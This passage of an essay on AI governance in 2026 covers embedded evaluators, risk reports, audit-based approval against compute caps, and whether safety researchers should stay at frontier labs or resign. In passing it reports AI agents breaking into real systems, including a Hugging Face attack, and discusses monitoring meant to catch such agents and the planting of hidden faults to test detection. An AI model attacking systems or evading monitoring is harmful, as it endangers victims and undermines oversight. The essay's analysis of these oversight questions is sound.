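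Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement. Even supervisors with legal authority don't always use it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. The Federal Reserve concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

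Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, which gives evaluators something specific to criticise. If the company justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals are creating similar risks anyway, it must explain that reasoning, and its board must approve the report. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements, as METR did when it criticised the February report. But the chief executive and another senior employee normally make the final decision, and no reviewer can stop a model.

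Anthropic's delay of a training run is better evidence of sincerity than a report, because the delay was expensive. Lotz reports that Amodei said no security incident or credible fear of one had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if necessary. Amodei announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when new shareholders might have preferred a faster schedule. The delay is weak evidence about whether the company could stop for long, since its research continued.

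The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, an independent rating of AI companies, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, in July 2025, but gave no company better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and these grades predate the events of 2026. Still, they illustrate Mowshowitz's objection that the best company in an industry can fall far short of what safety requires.

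### Safety arguments or limits on compute?

Amodei proposes that the government be able to block unsafe models. Someone would then have to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and the AI Futures Project doubts that anyone can do this reliably yet.

Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve the models. He expects that dangerous models would often pass, and that the companies would then continue as before "with a stamp of approval". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

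The number of models makes this harder. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of new frontier models are dangerous and that auditors catch 60% of those. Each new model then has an 8% chance of being both dangerous and approved. Over ten models, the chance that at least one dangerous model gets through is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. Without auditors it would be 89%, so they help, but not enough. If they caught 95% of dangerous models, the chance would fall to about 10%.

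Westover has other objections that would hold even if the auditors were perfect. A rival might steal a company's methods before the company had built anything too dangerous to release, and a rule about releases wouldn't prevent that. Companies might also avoid tests that could embarrass them, such as the hacking test in July, if bad behaviour there could halt their work. And rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, a point that the history of Anthropic's policy supports.

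The project would rather limit the work that makes AI more capable than wait for proof that a particular model is dangerous. Westover suggests temporary national rules that might bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or cap the compute used for that research at zero or at 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Companies would use the time to improve their security, advance alignment and develop a better science of risk assessment.

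Such limits also need checking. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors verify the figures. He argues that nearly every form of pacing, including a waiting period, needs this because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

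An auditor can probably count chips more easily than judge a model's intentions. But somebody must still decide whether an experiment counts as safety research, and a company has a strong incentive to choose the label that lets the work continue. Limiting compute also slows both harmless and dangerous improvements.

These work better together than as alternatives. In the example above, halving the number of new models from ten to five lowers the chance of approving a dangerous one from 57% to 34%, even if the auditors get no better. Lifland has doubts about risk assessment, but he supports giving the government power to block models because he trusts the companies' judgement of their own risks even less. The remaining dispute is whether to slow down before the auditors object or only afterwards.

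### What record would change people's minds?

Over the next year, a company could best show its sincerity by giving up something valuable because an outsider objected. For example, embedded evaluators might report that Anthropic's next model was not ready to train in January. If the company then postponed training again and published the evaluators' reasons, that would be much stronger evidence than a delay whose length it chose itself. If it trained the model anyway, or removed the objections from the public report, even many incrementalists would have reason to trust it less.

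If a company with a clear lead over its competitors gives up some of that lead to work on safety, as Anthropic has promised to do, voluntary restraint will look more realistic. It will look much less realistic if OpenAI drops its commitment to stop at the Critical level, or if Anthropic changes its threshold again after another model comes close to it.

The next serious incident will help show how well companies can now detect misbehaving agents. A company that catches its agents within hours and stops them before they reach anyone else will have improved a great deal since July. If the victim again discovers the attack first, the new monitoring will have failed at its most important task.

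Evaluators could test a company's safety work without waiting for an accident by secretly giving some models a dangerous fault and seeing whether the company's normal procedures caught it before release. Catching ten faults out of ten would be encouraging but still consistent with missing about a quarter of such faults. A company would have to catch 59 in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in twenty, and that result would cover only the kinds of faults that evaluators know how to create.

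## Is more gained by working inside the companies or outside them?

People who distrust an AI company's safety work still have to decide whether to do that work themselves, and in the autumn of 2026, people with very similar fears made opposite choices. Someone who expects the company to build superintelligence whatever happens may want to be there when it does, while someone who thinks public pressure could stop the company may prefer to leave and explain why.

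### What insiders can do

Insiders can study models that nobody else can reach, such as the unreleased one that outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack couldn't query. Employees can also shape a model before anyone uses it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude and the written constitution behind it, which affect every copy of Claude.

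Employees can also object to a risky test or launch before the public knows about it. Many fear that this influence would be lost if they left. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who feel trapped because "less conscientious people take their place" if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

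The useful comparison is between the company with a particular person in the job and the same company after that person leaves. People often apply this test to capabilities work or to safety work, but not to both. If a replacement would do 90% as much, quitting a capabilities job barely slows the company, and staying in a safety job barely helps. In either case, the decision depends mostly on what the person could achieve elsewhere.

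A replacement might also be equally skilled but less willing to raise an alarm. Suppose a conscientious employee would report a dangerous model half the time and the replacement only a fifth of the time. Keeping the conscientious employee then raises the chance of stopping the model by 3 percentage points if managers act on 10% of such reports, and by 18 points if they act on 60%. The warnings that went unheeded at OpenAI before the July attack suggest the lower figure is plausible.

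This calculation changes when many people leave together. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that treating resignation as a purely individual decision is limiting, because protests work better when more people join. A company can easily replace one alignment researcher, but not fifty in a month. A group can also threaten to leave unless the company meets a specific demand. That threat will weaken as AI takes over more of the research, so employees who plan to use it have a reason to act soon.

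### What staying costs

Safety researchers can speed up the AI race without training models themselves, by helping their company attract people who do. According to Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic mainly because of its reputation for safety and worked on pretraining research, which makes models more capable. Anthropic's safety staff had helped create that reputation.

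Safety work also makes models easier to sell. Some researchers think much of it hides faults instead of removing them, and that companies would have run into commercial trouble sooner if nobody had agreed to patch their early chatbots. Others reply that the companies would have found less responsible people, who would also have hidden the faults and would have cared less about them.

Working at a company may also distort a person's judgement. One participant in the 2023 pause debate recalled becoming much more positive about advertising after starting work at Google, then slowly losing that view after leaving. AI researchers have far more money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon resigned two months before his equity vested and told the outlet that he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation.

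However, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. If money simply blinded people to danger, senior staff should be the least worried. Money may instead distort what people decide to do about the danger. Someone can accept a frightening estimate of the risk and still find it convenient to believe that their own job reduces it.

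Limits on what employees can say are now more informal than they were. Until 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees risked losing their vested equity if they wouldn't promise not to criticise the company. In an older statement on *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, Anthropic said its employees never risked vested equity in this way. It admitted that it had put standard non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and some foreign contracts, and promised not to enforce them against people who raise safety concerns. Employees who want to give interviews still depend on the company's trust, and Carlsmith showed his essay to Anthropic's communications staff before he published it.

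Leaving doesn't remove all these pressures. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argues that money and status draw the whole field towards cooperation with the companies. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), by far the largest funder of AI safety, once made a very large grant that secured a seat on OpenAI's board, but by Douglas's account it has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. Junior researchers compete for mentors at the companies, and some avoid criticising Anthropic even though they work elsewhere. These examples suggest that fewer people are trying outside pressure than would if the incentives were equal, though they don't prove that outside pressure achieves more.

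### Bengio's appeal

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the people he trained and those who learned from his work. He asks safety-minded researchers to resign, and begins by describing his own motivated reasoning. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he assumed that someone else would fix any remote danger in time. After ChatGPT's release, he could no longer believe this.

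Bengio doesn't condemn people who stay at AI companies, and he accepts that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work there isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the claim that a particular company or country must win because it is the most responsible, since he thinks none is prepared to build AI safely.

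If he is right about that, it matters much less whether a careful or a careless person does the job. But if careful developers can make the risk very small, as Amodei believes, it matters a great deal who does it. So the disagreement about where to work depends partly on the earlier one about whether present methods could ever be good enough.

Bengio also needs staff for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded, which is trying to build AI that won't scheme. He writes that it lacks "time, and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. His need for staff gives him an interest in the outcome, though a much smaller one than an employee with shares has. LawZero also makes his appeal more practical, because a researcher who leaves can keep doing technical work.

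### The case against an exodus

Three weeks later, in an essay that has become the main case against such appeals, Alexander attacked the idea that worried employees should quit regardless of whether they work on capabilities or alignment and how their company compares with its rivals. He thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and his fallback plan requires the leading companies to have the best possible alignment teams. A mass departure would weaken those teams and, in his view, barely raise the chance of a pause.

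Suppose, for illustration, that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening, and that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving with a pause and a 50% chance without one if companies have good alignment teams. The overall chance of survival is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 53%. If an exodus lowered the chance of survival without a pause to 45%, it would have to raise the chance of a pause to about 23% to be worthwhile. If it lowered the chance of survival without a pause only to 49%, raising the chance of a pause to about 13% would be enough. Someone who thinks company alignment teams make little difference should therefore find Alexander's argument weak, even if they share his pessimism about a treaty.

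Mowshowitz calls the need to prepare for failure Alexander's strongest point. But he expects moderate calls for a halt, including public resignations, to improve the odds whether or not a pause succeeds. He thinks only extreme calls would clearly damage the fallback plan.

Vitalik Buterin has a more basic objection to the plan, based on a test from Alexander's own older writing. Alexander favoured "asymmetric weapons", methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Racing ahead because "we are the good guys" fails this test, since every developer can say it. Employees can fail it in the same way, because people at several rival companies can each believe that a less careful person would replace them. Some of them may be right, but they can't all be.

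Irving's proposal that a company pause on its own gives employees something to ask for without resigning. They needn't lose their jobs in a pause, because the company would give them other work. He also thinks a company may find it easier to stop now than to promise to stop later, because the promise would require it to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies rarely do.

### Four people, four choices

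| Person | Position | Choice in 2026 | What the person has said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Resigned in September | "Neither company is acting responsibly" |
| Joe Benton | Member of Anthropic's safety team | Left in late August to join METR | Outsiders must be able to see and check what companies are doing |
| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science at Anthropic | Stayed | Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
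| Paul Christiano | Former head of alignment work at OpenAI | Joined OpenAI's board in September | Companies should pause improvements in AI methods until they can protect their models and secrets |

Coxon and Hubinger differ less than their choices suggest, because they had different jobs. When Coxon left, the company lost a pretraining researcher who was making its models stronger, whereas if Hubinger left, it would lose the head of alignment science, who is trying to make them safe. Antonin reports that Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work is sincere, but that people under pressure to race have to cut corners. A person could accept this and still think Hubinger should stay.

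Benton used to work under Hubinger and takes Hubinger's fears seriously. He left before Coxon's announcement, about two weeks before writing his essay. He thinks governments are unlikely to restrain AI while they can't see its progress, since a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. His new job at METR gives him more independence than Hubinger has, but METR depends on the AI companies for access, and he may see less than he did when he worked for one.

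Benton also asks for less than Coxon. He thinks holding AI progress at its present pace could be a success, whereas Coxon has suggested that a coordinated slowdown might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities. People who leave a company don't necessarily support a halt, and Christiano has argued for one kind of pause while sitting on a company's board.

Christiano has more formal power than any researcher. Directors choose the chief executive, and under an agreement OpenAI made with Delaware's attorney general in 2025, the board's safety committee can halt the release of a model. But such power can be fragile. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

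That episode is also the best evidence that employees can force a company to change course if they act together. But those employees were defending a popular chief executive and the value of their own shares. Threatening to leave unless the company slowed down would mean giving up money, so fewer would probably join.

### Experts or campaigners?

Whether people work inside or outside the companies also affects what kind of community forms around AI safety. During the 2023 debate Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, described two futures for that community. In one, it becomes the community that knows the most about the newest models, so the best young researchers join it, and when the public demands regulation there are plenty of competent people to design it.

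In the other future, AI safety resembles the environmental movement. It reaches more people but drives away experts, exaggerates the harm from existing models and opposes useful research, as some environmentalists have opposed nuclear energy. Ngo said that people at AI safety gatherings had called a friend of his, a machine learning researcher, "worse than Hitler". Ngo thought public advocacy could be valuable, but that campaigning for a pause risked pushing the community towards this future.

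Ngo admitted that he had caricatured both futures, and critics thought his argument depended largely on the caricature. One critic reversed it, suggesting that the experts might make steady progress that comes too late, while drawing talented people into building stronger AI. The campaigners might build broad coalitions and win new laws, just as environmentalists helped move hundreds of billions of dollars into clean energy. Another critic called the choice false, since a community can accept activists' true claims and reject their false ones. A third thought people were turning to advocacy because they expected dangerous AI sooner, not because they had given up on technical research.

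Ngo left OpenAI the following year. The events of 2026 fit neither of the futures he described well, because technical experts did much of the campaigning. Coxon, Benton, Bengio and Hubinger all drew authority from their research. More than a thousand company employees signed a public letter, which suggests that advocacy had not driven experts away, at least when the request was moderate. Ngo's warning is more relevant to a campaign that treats everyone at a frontier company as an enemy, since such a campaign would alienate the colleagues whose public support made Coxon's own warning more credible.

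### The employees' letter

The employees who signed the July letter on pacing spoke out together while keeping their jobs. By early September, Nolan put their number at more than 1,300, including senior researchers at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They addressed the government partly because companies can't easily arrange a slowdown on their own. Benton points out that firms that agreed to slow down together could currently face antitrust liability. The letter asked only for the tools to make a slowdown possible. This modest request probably helped it gain senior signatures, but it also allowed a company to welcome the letter and continue without slowing down.

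### What caused the September shift?

Amodei called for slower progress on 12 September, three days after Coxon's resignation became public. The events of the preceding months make this less clear evidence that quitting works than the timing alone suggests.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic calls for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models broke into real systems, and employees publish their letter |
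| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks |
| 26 August | Investigators publish their report on the Hugging Face attack |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a model much more powerful than Astra |
| 9 September | Coxon's resignation becomes public |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his call to slow down |

The June proposal, covered in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, shows that Anthropic was already considering slower development three months before Coxon left. In his essay, Amodei also committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, and METR's staff had begun their long visit in August. Three days would have been very little time to develop such a plan from scratch.

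Colleagues inside may have influenced him before that. Jared Kaplan had signed the employees' letter, so at least one of Anthropic's founders publicly wanted the means to slow down. But nobody outside the company knows what its leaders told one another in private. Inside influence is generally hard to judge because, when it works, the only visible result may be a decision that the chief executive presents as his own.

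The summer's incidents are the best-documented influence on Amodei's change of mind, because he named the Hugging Face attack as a reason for it. They also drew attention to Coxon's resignation. Yglesias (2026), in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, recalls thinking little of the resignation at first and says it became a huge national story after the attack. A similar announcement a year earlier might have gone almost unnoticed.

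Outside pressure probably had more influence on when Amodei spoke and how many people listened. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and that the company heads' calls for a slowdown increased it further. The other chief executives who backed Amodei were responding to an alarmed public as well as to his argument.

The three-day gap can't settle whether the resignation triggered the essay's publication, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it did, and that a triggered essay would have had a 60% chance of appearing within three days. If Amodei would otherwise have published at some random point in a ten-week period, the chance of the essay appearing in those three days anyway is 3 in 70, and their estimate should rise to about 78%. But if the incidents and the August report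 had already made him likely to publish within a particular three-week period, that chance is 3 in 21, and their estimate should rise only to about 51%. Even if the resignation was the trigger, it would explain only the date, since Amodei might have published the same plan a month later.

Coxon's resignation involved pressure from inside Anthropic as well as outside. Several researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan notes that this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Marks, for example, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Anthropic could more easily have dismissed Coxon as one of a group of unhappy former employees if Marks and Hubinger had already resigned, but they might have had no occasion to speak publicly if Coxon had stayed.
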